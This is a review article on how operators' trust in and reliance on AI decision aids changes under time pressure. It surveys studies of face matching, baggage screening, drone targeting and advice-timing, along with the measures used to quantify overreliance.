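# Calibrating operators' trust in AI decision support under time pressure

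## What does it mean to trust an AI aid to the right degree?

AI decision support is software that advises a person on a case but leaves the final decision to them. Baggage screeners, air traffic controllers, clinicians and drone operators use it, often with only seconds for each case. The advice is usually good but sometimes wrong, so the person has to choose each time whether to follow it. Researchers who study trust calibration examine how well people make that choice and what would help them improve.

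A border officer might compare a traveller with their passport photograph and think the faces look slightly different, while a facial recognition system displays the word "same" and a queue waits. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) recreated this situation in a laboratory. In the study, 129 members of the public saw pairs of unfamiliar faces for two, five or ten seconds. They answered "same" or "different", saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, then gave a final answer. Participants knew in advance that the system was right on 92.3 per cent of the pairs. However, nothing on the screen marked the six pairs out of 78 that it got wrong, so participants could not determine from the accuracy figure whether any particular answer was right.

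Researchers call the recognition system the aid and the officer the operator. The aid's reliability is the share of cases in which its advice is correct.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the concepts come from two older papers on automation in settings such as cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, which leads to an intention and then to behaviour if circumstances allow. That behaviour is reliance, which means following the aid's advice or letting it change the answer.

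Lack of time is one reason operators' reliance on an aid may not match their trust in it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. If an aid displays its advice unasked, time pressure could also lead an officer who distrusts the system to follow it anyway, because there is no time to make a proper comparison.

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 people to rate, from 0 to 10, their trust in a face-matching aid and their confidence in their own ability. Trust averaged 7.5 and self-confidence averaged 5.9. The more a participant's trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they tended to gain from the aid, though the correlation was moderate (0.32).

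The link between reported trust and reliance can be weaker still. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which university students would graduate and which would drop out, with advice from a simulated aid that was right in 11 of 15 cases. There was no time pressure. The correlation between reported trust and the share of advice that people followed was only 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation. Participants who rated their knowledge of the subject as poor reported less trust in the aid, but their reliance on it did not differ. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what operators do.

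### Following too much and following too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. A common cause is frequent false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the danger is. If one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, and a system catches every impostor but also flags one honest traveller in a hundred, about ten in every eleven alarms are false. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the performance of the people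 who must work with it.

Research on AI advice has narrowed these ideas to single decisions. Overreliance now usually means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Usage still varies. Spillner and colleagues, for example, use "overtrust" to mean accepting incorrect recommendations, which is an action rather than an attitude. An override is any final decision that goes against the advice, so it can correct an error or introduce one.

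Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It is a cause of overreliance, but the two are distinct. An officer who never checks will still be right most of the time if the aid is good, and careful checking does not always stop an officer from following wrong advice on a hard pair of faces.

### The two parts of calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches the aid's reliability. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above and distrust below. But an operator whose trust matches the aid's overall reliability can still trust it too much on some tasks and too little on others, because no aid is equally good at everything.

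Suppose a face-matching aid is right on 90 of 100 pairs. It is right on 78 of the 80 pairs that use recent photographs, but on only 12 of the 20 that use old ones. An officer who believes the aid is right nine times in ten is correct about its overall accuracy, but trusts it slightly too little on recent photographs and far too much on old ones.

So calibration also requires telling the cases where the aid is good from those where it is bad. Lee and See divide this second part into three. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity is how much trust attaches to particular functions or modes of a system, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

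The right level of trust helps little if the operator can't tell when to follow the aid and when to override it. Suppose the officer knows the aid is 90 per cent reliable, so he follows it on 90 pairs and overrides it on ten picked at random. On average he gets 81 of the 90 right and one of the ten, or 82 in total. He would have averaged 90 by following the aid every time. Overriding helps only in the right cases, and which cases those are depends partly on how good the operator's own answer would be.

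Telling people how accurate an aid is also does not guarantee that they will trust it to the right degree. Carragher and colleagues told participants that the aid would be right on 95 per cent of trials. Before using it, participants estimated its accuracy at 88 per cent on average, and predicted that they would be 81.5 per cent accurate with its help.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration presupposes a known correct answer. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly picks the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is injured. Whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree seems irrelevant. I would not apply the concept of calibration to advice of that kind, but the objection has much less force for tasks like face matching, where two photographs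 either show the same person or do not.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers who study reliance usually look at how the advice changes a person's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice and for a final answer afterwards. This order is called advice-second. In the advice-first order, the operator sees the advice before forming an answer and gives only a final answer.

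The aid in the earlier example is right on 90 of 100 pairs. Suppose the officer's first answers are right on 70, and the officer gives the following final answers after seeing the advice.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 65 | agreed from the start |
| wrong | right | right | 15 | switched to right advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | 10 | overrode right advice |
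| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | switched to wrong advice |
| right | wrong | right | 2 | overrode wrong advice |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 | shared the aid's mistake |

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 88 per cent. This exaggerates the aid's influence, because on 70 of those pairs the officer had already given the same answer. The switch rate excludes those pairs. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements on which the person changes to the aid's answer, which here is 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. The two measures can differ widely in practice; Spillner and colleagues found an agreement rate of 73 per cent and a switch rate of 35 per cent.

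The simplest overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator ends up following, which is 8 out of 10 here, or 80 per cent. But on five of those eight pairs, the officer had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Counting only the pairs that the officer first got right gives 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same three pairs by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 10 per cent. All three figures describe the same decisions, so overreliance rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define the rate in the same way.

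*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures that avoid some of this confusion. Relative AI reliance is how often the operator switches to the AI's advice when the operator's first answer is wrong and the advice is right (15 of 25 cases, or 60 per cent). Relative self-reliance is how often the operator keeps the first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong (2 of 5, or 40 per cent).

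Numerical answers allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a drone operator counts 20 vehicles, sees the aid's count of 30 and settles on 26, the operator has moved 6 of the 10 vehicles toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.6. Zero means that the operator ignored the advice, and one means that the operator adopted it fully. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a first count of 29, advice of 30 and a final count of 27 give −2. The measure's set-up comes from research on advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this set-up as the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

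Accuracy raises a different problem because it combines sensitivity and bias, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is the ability to tell impostors from honest travellers, and bias is the readiness to say "different" whatever the faces look like. One officer stops 80 of 100 impostors and 20 of 100 honest travellers, while a more suspicious officer stops 95 and 48. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, converts each officer's two rates to positions on the bell curve and subtracts one from the other. It is about 1.7 for both officers, although the first judges 80 per cent of travellers correctly and the second under 74 per cent.

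Overall accuracy can rise while people miss more impostors, as *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) shows. Eighty students judged, without an aid, whether 200 pairs of faces showed the same person, and only 15 pairs showed different people. Between the first and last blocks of trials, accuracy on matching pairs rose from 66 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on mismatches fell from 74 to 53 per cent. The students' sensitivity, or ability to tell matches from mismatches, did not change reliably, but they had drifted towards answering "same". Because most pairs were matches, this drift raised their overall accuracy from about 67 to 79 per cent.

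The same arithmetic can test the second part of calibration, counting an override of wrong advice as a hit and an override of right advice as a false alarm. The officer in the table overrode the aid 2 of the 10 times it was wrong and 10 of the 90 times it was right. That gives a d′ of about 0.4, so the overrides were only weakly related to the aid's errors.

### Kinds of time pressure

An operator who forms their own answer first needs both observation time, to study the case before the advice appears, and decision time, to weigh the advice before giving a final answer. Reliance on the advice often rises under time pressure, but experiments create that pressure in several ways.

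Some studies remove the stimulus after a set time. Hua and colleagues showed faces for two, five or ten seconds, then let participants take as long as they liked over both answers. This limits observation time but not decision time. It also means that a participant who answered "same" and then sees that the AI answered "different" has to rely on memory, whereas a border officer can usually look again.

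Other experiments set a deadline to respond. If the clock starts when the case and the advice appear together, the operator has to divide the time between examining the case and deciding, whereas a clock that starts only when the advice appears limits just the time to decide. A visible countdown shows operators how much time remains, which may help some of them pace themselves but also gives them something to watch other than the case.

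When a time limit applies to the whole session, operators can spend less time on some cases and more on others. Fysh and Bindemann showed their students a row of figures representing the queue and a speed gauge whose needle entered a red zone when they fell behind. The target averaged between ten and two seconds per pair over a block of 40, and students could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time later. Passport control is more like this than like a task in which the photograph disappears. Fysh and Bindemann cite a British target of processing 95 per cent of European passengers within 25 minutes of their joining the queue.

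The stated time limit matters less than whether it makes people answer faster than they otherwise would. According to Hua and colleagues, several studies found that people with no time limit match a pair of faces in five to six seconds, so a ten-second limit should affect few of them. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) also used on-screen displays to show participants whether they would meet a time target. Response times in its experiments stayed below 2.5 seconds even when ten were available.

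These methods can raise reliance for different reasons. An operator who saw two faces for only two seconds has a weak first answer and good reason to lean on a reliable aid. An operator who studied the faces at length but has one second to consider the advice may have a strong first answer and no time to work out why the aid disagrees. Both may switch to the aid's answer at the same rate, but the first may be using the aid sensibly while the second is giving up a better answer.

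## Do operators follow an AI aid more when time is short?

People usually follow an aid more when they are short of time, but the increase is often small, and some experiments show no increase. Following the aid more does not necessarily mean trusting it more, because hurried people make more mistakes, which gives a good aid more to correct.

### Finding targets from a simulated drone

Much of the early evidence comes from a series of experiments by Rice, Keller and their colleagues, which began with the conference paper *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), they asked participants to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to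 evaluate its recommendations. This extra dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when the aid was poor.

Hurrying can improve performance if it leads an operator to rely more on an accurate aid. Suppose an operator working alone judges 80 of 100 images correctly when there is time and 70 in a hurry. The operator accepts the aid's answer on 50 images when there is time and on 90 in a hurry, and judges the rest alone. If the aid is 95 per cent reliable, hurrying raises the operator's score from 87.5 to 92.5, because the operator's weaker judgement decides only ten images. If the aid is 60 per cent reliable, hurrying lowers the score from 70 to 61.

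*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises another experiment, in which Rice and Keller found a similar pattern. Participants with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply with the aid and equalled or beat it. The researchers call this compliance a "time pressure heuristic", a rule of thumb people use when hurried. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could cure underreliance on very reliable systems.

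Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and the heuristic helped less when the targets were easy. This makes sense if people can find easy targets about as well as the aid can, because following the aid more often would then improve their results little.

The habit of complying can outlast the time pressure. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University did two sessions with an aid that was 95 per cent reliable. Each student worked under time pressure in both sessions, in neither, in only the first or in only the second. Those who had been hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again. They had learned that complying worked, and they kept doing it even when they had more time to overrule the aid. The habit was useful with an aid this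 good, but it would have made them less accurate if the aid had become much worse between sessions.

A similar carry-over appeared in a different task. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people recruited online played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by working through logical rules. The simulated aid recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 per cent, and a wrong one in the remaining 20 per cent. To create time pressure, a countdown showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could go over it.

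In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Participants who saw the advice first followed inferior or wrong recommendations 51 per cent of the time without the timer and 56 per cent with it, but the difference was not significant. People who had worked with the timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either entirely with the timer or entirely without it. Overreliance in the advice-first group was then significantly higher with the timer. Experiments that put the same people through hurried and unhurried blocks may therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure.

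The clearest contrary result comes from baggage screening. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search each X-ray image for a gun or knife. On half of the trials, participants had an aid that was 85 per cent reliable and whose errors were mostly false alarms. They viewed each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of each bag they inspected.

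Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that people depended more on the aid when they had less time, although accuracy was lower with five seconds (83.7 per cent) than with ten (90.4 per cent). Participants with the aid searched less of the bags that held no weapon, but this reduction was not reliably larger under time pressure.

Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier studies imposed much stronger time pressure, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid. Their participants also had little reason to follow it, since they averaged 88.3 per cent without it and 86.3 per cent with it. With only 21 people in the five-second group and 24 in the ten-second group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in reliance. Still, the result suggests that a shorter deadline does not necessarily make people defer to an aid that is no better than they are.

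### Matching faces

The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues gives more detail because participants answered both before and after seeing the advice. They saw 26 pairs at each of the three viewing times, and half of the pairs in each set showed the same person. The advice came from a real face recognition network that had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers created the aid's six errors, two at each viewing time, by reversing the network's answer on pairs that were relatively difficult for it.

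| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Final answers that were right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

(The first row follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report for first and final answers combined.)

People changed their answers significantly more often after viewing a pair for two or five seconds than for ten, but the difference between two and five seconds was not significant. The effect was small, since viewing for two seconds instead of ten led to less than one extra change in 26 pairs. The aid also made up for some of the lost viewing time. First answers were almost five percentage points less accurate after two seconds than after ten, but final answers were only about two points less accurate.

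Participants were still far from following the aid blindly. They knew that copying its answer every time would score 92.3 per cent, yet even after two seconds, when they relied on it most, they scored almost 15 points lower. Time pressure increased their reliance only slightly, although relying on the aid more would have improved their scores.

Hua and colleagues had also expected people under more time pressure to accept more of the aid's errors. When the aid was wrong about a pair, its advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44 per cent of its starting level after two seconds, 45 per cent after five and 31 per cent after ten. These differences were not statistically significant, but each person saw only two such pairs at each viewing time, so the experiment could have missed a real increase. The reductions were larger at the two shorter times than at ten seconds, which is consistent with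 the researchers' prediction.

The overall finding also comes from the second of two attempts. The first used an easier set of faces, and its results followed the predicted pattern but were not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that participants had been too accurate on their own to need much help, so they chose a harder test. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the effect may be hard to detect among people who are already good at the task.

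Participants rated each answer as a guess, "probably" or "definitely". Their confidence was closely related to how often they switched to the aid's answer:

| Confidence in first answer | First answers that were right | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57.1% | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 63.2% | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definitely | 73.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

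In the table, people switched towards wrong advice about as readily as towards right advice at every level of confidence, but the last two columns give percentages of all pairs, including those on which the person already agreed with the aid. When participants disagreed with the aid, they gave up an estimated 40 per cent of their right answers to follow wrong advice (138 switches) and fixed about half of the mistakes that the aid could have corrected (1,513 switches). They were therefore only somewhat better at telling good advice from bad than the table implies.

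Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to when they needed help. More than a quarter of the answers they called definite were wrong. With the aid, participants corrected about two-thirds of their mistaken guesses, but only about a quarter of the mistakes they had felt sure about.

### Worse first answers lead to more switching

Hua and colleagues note a simpler explanation for the increase in switching. People who see a pair of faces only briefly make more mistakes in their first answers, so a reliable aid disagrees with them more often and they have more opportunities to switch. They may be no more likely to switch in any given disagreement than people who have more time.

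Suppose a border officer's first answers are right on 80 of 100 pairs with ample time and on 65 in a hurry. The aid is right on 90, and its errors are unrelated to the officer's. In both conditions, the officer switches to the aid's answer in half of the cases where they disagree.

| | With time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are right | 80 | 65 |
| Disagreements with the aid | 26 | 38 |
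| Switches to the aid's answer | 13 | 19 |
| Final answers that are right | 85 | 77.5 |
| Final answers that match the aid | 87 | 81 |

The officer switches to the aid's answer almost 50 per cent more often in a hurry and gains 12.5 right answers from the aid instead of five. Both changes look like greater reliance, but when the aid disagrees, the officer is just as likely to switch as before. The share of final answers that match the aid falls from 87 to 81 per cent, so a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that time pressure had reduced reliance.

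This could explain most of what Hua and colleagues found. First answers were wrong on 32.4 per cent of pairs after ten seconds and on 37.2 per cent after two, an increase of about 15 per cent, while answer changes increased by about 20 per cent. This comparison is rough because a wrong first answer doesn't conflict with the aid's answer when the aid makes the same mistake. The aid's overall benefit also suggests that people made similar use of it at all three viewing times, since it reduced mistakes by about 40 per cent after two or five seconds and by 38 per cent after ten.

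The switch rate removes much of this problem because it counts only disagreements. The weight of advice also accounts for the original disagreement. By that measure, pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) relied more on an AI under time pressure, with an average weight of 0.54, compared with 0.48 without it. They may not have trusted the AI more, though, since a rushed first estimate deserves less weight.

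This objection applies less to the drone experiments in which the aid was highly reliable. If time pressure had only worsened people's judgement, their final answers would have been less accurate, as in the officer's case. Rice and colleagues found that performance improved under time pressure, so their participants must have been using the aid differently. Their result with the unreliable aid is more ambiguous. Participants may have done worse because they followed bad advice more often, but hurrying would probably have worsened their own judgement anyway.

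### Planning, queues and penalties

In the experiments described so far, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it. Many systems give help only on request, and time pressure can affect how often operators ask. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied this in a simulation where participants assigned missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the software for a plan. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The software's plans always met the strict requirements, such as using the right type of warhead, but were usually not the best available.

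Each participant did one scenario with a comfortable five-minute limit and another that began the same way, but in which new orders reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan. The odds of using the software more often were twice as high in the scenario with new orders. Neither overall performance nor the common sequences of actions that participants used to build their plans differed significantly between the two scenarios.

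The change of orders shortened the available time and also gave participants a second planning problem, so some of the additional calls may reflect additional work. Boussemart and colleagues checked that people used the software about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios, but that check does not separate the effect of hurrying from the effect of planning again.

Time pressure also seems to have stopped some participants from using the software. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others had refused to use it because they expected to produce a better plan by hand. The participant with the best result under time pressure considered the software's plan good enough, accepted it and then reassigned a pair of missiles. An aid that people have to call up may therefore go unused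 when it would save them the most time.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers in Brussels to act as drone operators. Participants had four or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI recommendation. The researchers had predicted that people would rely more on the AI under time pressure, but the only effect on attack decisions they report came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent of moral dilemmas.

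However, the rate of attack is a poor measure of reliance, because it stays the same if a hurried operator follows one more recommendation to attack and one more to hold fire. Salatino and colleagues did find that people felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had only four seconds, with the average rating falling from 73 to 71 on a scale from −100 to 100. Having AI advice lowered it from 75 to 69.

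In service work, pressure often comes from a growing queue instead of a limit on each decision. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this in a laboratory experiment in which participants made recommendations to simulated customers. They varied how fast customers arrived and how good the algorithm's advice was. The experiment had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

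In *Algorithm Reliance*, both a heavier load and a better algorithm made participants more willing to use the advice. But they served customers faster than people who had no algorithm only when the load was heavy and the algorithm was good. In that condition, they became especially fast in later periods, as they increasingly followed the advice by default. In the other conditions, using the advice didn't save time, partly because participants still deliberated over whether to accept it.

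Financial pressure can have different effects from a time limit. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People do little better than chance on this task. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right on exactly half of them, and they did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

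Every participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. One paid a bonus of 50 cents for every right answer, another also deducted 80 cents for every wrong one, and the third paid the bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen. One group saw the AI's advice alone, another saw it with highlighted words that had influenced the AI's classification, and a third saw it with a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

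The penalty made people more careful, but not consistently better at using the advice. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answers and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. With no explanation, they resisted wrong advice less often than with the simple bonus. With highlighted words, they accepted right advice more often and resisted wrong advice about as well. With written explanations, they did worse on both measures.

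The time limit had a more consistent effect. Participants took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, so they hurried more than they needed to. Those who saw written explanations became significantly less likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer and to reject wrong advice after a correct one. The group with highlighted words also did worse on both measures. Participants with no explanation mainly became less likely to reject wrong advice.

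Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI, and one participant reported simply going along with it on the timed reviews. However, greater reliance does not fully fit the results, because it would have led people to accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Participants who saw explanations accepted less right advice and more wrong advice, which suggests that they became worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The evidence for each person is thin, because only four of the eight reviews in each condition came with wrong advice, and people had typically judged only about two of those four correctly initially.

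## Does it matter whether time is short before or after the advice appears?

Haduong and Smith set a single 30-second limit for reading the review, giving a first answer and considering the AI's advice, so their results can't show which of these the limit impaired most. Too little time to study a case and too little time to weigh the advice can have opposite effects on reliance, and those effects also depend on whether the operator sees the advice before or after forming an answer.

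### Time to look and time to decide

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied observation time and decision time separately. Non-expert participants did a spatial reasoning task and a counting task. They gave a first answer without help, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

Swaroop and colleagues found that people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to make the final decision. Cutting observation time did not consistently increase reliance; the effect depended on the task. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, and they acted more independently of the AI when a task engaged their reasoning more.

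Hurried people may have followed the AI less because they had already answered when the advice appeared, and keeping that answer was the quickest option. To change it, they had to compare it with the advice, perhaps look at the case again, and decide which was right. If time ran out before they finished, their original answer stood.

Disagreements also take longer than agreements. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people spent 54 per cent as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. Suppose a border officer needs three seconds to confirm an answer that the aid shares and five and a half to settle a disagreement. A four-second limit would not affect the agreements but would cut short every disagreement, when the advice could change the result.

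Hard cases may need more time at both stages. In the same experiment, when a person took twice as long over the first decision, they took 26 per cent longer over the second.

The variation in the effect of observation time is less surprising. People can roughly count the cars in a car park at a glance, but someone who has only half finished rotating a shape in their head may have no answer. A shorter look should therefore increase reliance on advice more in some tasks than in others. Hua and colleagues limited only observation time and found a small increase in reliance during face matching.

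### Why more time can raise or lower reliance

Later papers sometimes cite research on time pressure for the seemingly opposite claim that people with more time to decide are less likely to follow an AI blindly. The evidence for this claim comes from an experiment in which the advice came first.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as the number of absences and past failures. Participants practised on 15 students, learning the right answer each time, and the AI predicted about 85 per cent of these correctly. In the test, they saw the AI's prediction alongside each student's details. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early.

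The researchers reversed the AI's prediction for eight of the 36 students, choosing cases of medium difficulty that the AI had originally classified correctly. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25. For the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI about one time in ten, however long they had. The extra time therefore helped people reject advice that they had grounds to reject, without making them disagree more with the AI's other predictions.

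The evidence is fairly thin because each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit. Disagreement rose by an estimated one percentage point or so per second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

Extra time also seems to have done little to help participants catch the AI's own mistakes. The advice in the test was right for 21 of 36 students (58.3 per cent). The researchers had altered eight predictions to make them wrong, so the other seven errors were the AI's own. Participants disagreed with the AI on only about three of the 28 unaltered predictions. Even if all of those disagreements were over the AI's own errors, participants still followed more than half of the seven.

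Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that the results of Rastogi and Cao fit together because hurried people tend to stay close to whatever came first (anchoring). In Rastogi's experiment the AI's prediction came first, so extra time let people move away from it and towards their own knowledge. Cao's participants answered first, so extra time let them move towards the AI's advice.

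This explanation is convincing, but the experiments also differ in what participants could use the extra time for. In Rastogi's experiment, the clock started when the student's details and the prediction appeared together. Fifteen more seconds gave participants longer to study the details and to weigh the advice, and the extra time to study the details may have mattered more. The experiment does not show what would happen if participants had more time only to weigh the advice.

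Both claims could be true of the same people in the same experiment, because following an aid more often is different from following it blindly. Suppose an officer's first answers conflict with the aid's on 40 pairs of faces, and the aid is right on 30 of them.

| Time to weigh the advice | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | All switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 12 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 16 |
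| Ten seconds, used well | 21 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 23 |
| Ten seconds, used badly | 17 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 23 |

In both ten-second rows, the officer follows the aid more than with two seconds. Compared with the two-second case, the officer accepts half as many of the aid's errors in one row and 50% more in the other. The finding that people followed the AI more when they had longer to decide is compatible with both outcomes, so it doesn't show whether extra time increases or reduces blind adherence.

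### Which order holds up better in a hurry?

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) varied when an aid's advice appeared in a baggage-screening task. In the first experiment it appeared before participants inspected the bag, and in the second it appeared afterwards. Participants had 4.5 seconds to inspect some X-ray images and nine seconds for others. Some participants worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a much less reliable one.

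When the advice came before people inspected the bag, time pressure made them less accurate with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people working alone. So the aid made up for the shorter inspection only when people looked at the bag first.

One likely reason is that when the advice comes second, operators can use it to correct some of the extra mistakes caused by a rushed search. When the advice comes first, the rushed search is the last step, so there is no later chance to correct its mistakes. However, Rieger and Manzey compared the orders across two separate experiments, so some other difference between the experiments could have contributed.

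Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, although it did in the drone studies by Rice and colleagues. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so on balance they lost more right answers by overriding it than they gained.

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in one experiment, in which people prescribed medicines to aliens. A prescription scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an acceptable but inferior one and 0 for a wrong one, and the aid's recommendations averaged 0.70. Each recommendation came with a short reason that participants could check against the rules on the screen. People in the timed advice-second group saw a further countdown showing the recommended 20 seconds for reconsidering their first answer.

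The table gives the results of their second experiment, in which people worked for 20 minutes with or without the timer. Overreliance is the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that people followed.

| | Score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timer | Overreliance, without → with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
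| Advice-second | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Without the timer, the order of advice made no significant difference to people's scores, speed or overreliance. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were faster (p = 0.02) and overrelied more (p = 0.04) than those who saw it second. Overreliance in the advice-first group rose from 41 per cent without the timer to 59 per cent with it (p = 0.008).

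The advice-second group also overrelied slightly more with the timer. This does not necessarily conflict with Cao's finding that less decision time reduces reliance, because the timer also hurried people's first answers, and people have more reason to give up an answer they rushed. They could also exceed the recommended 20 seconds. Swaroop and colleagues note that they did not test the two phases separately.

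Under the timer, the advice-first group followed 15 percentage points more of the bad recommendations than the advice-second group, but scored only 0.02 lower, which was not a significant difference. The scoring explains much of this. Only 40 per cent of recommendations were less than the best, so the extra overreliance affected about six puzzles in every hundred. Half of the bad recommendations were for inferior rather than wrong medicines, and these still earned half a point. If the six extra cases were split evenly between the two kinds, they lowered the total score by at most 4.5 points per hundred puzzles, and by less if people would have got some of those puzzles wrong anyway. The same overreliance would do much more harm in a job where every bad recommendation is dangerous.

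### Habits and individual differences

In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, overreliance did not rise significantly (p = 0.13 for the advice-first group), probably because people kept up their faster pace after the timer disappeared. Participants who began without the timer behaved differently in that first block than in their next untimed block. An operator who learns the job during a rush might likewise keep treating the aid's advice the same way after the rush ends.

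Some people also consistently followed bad recommendations more often than others. The researchers split participants into two equal groups by how often they did this. In the second experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, both with and without the timer.

The half who overrelied less outscored both people without advice and the aid alone. The other half did not outscore both. This comparison is partly circular, because people who reject more bad advice have more chances to be right. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also grouped people by how much they overrelied in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten, and the pattern largely held.

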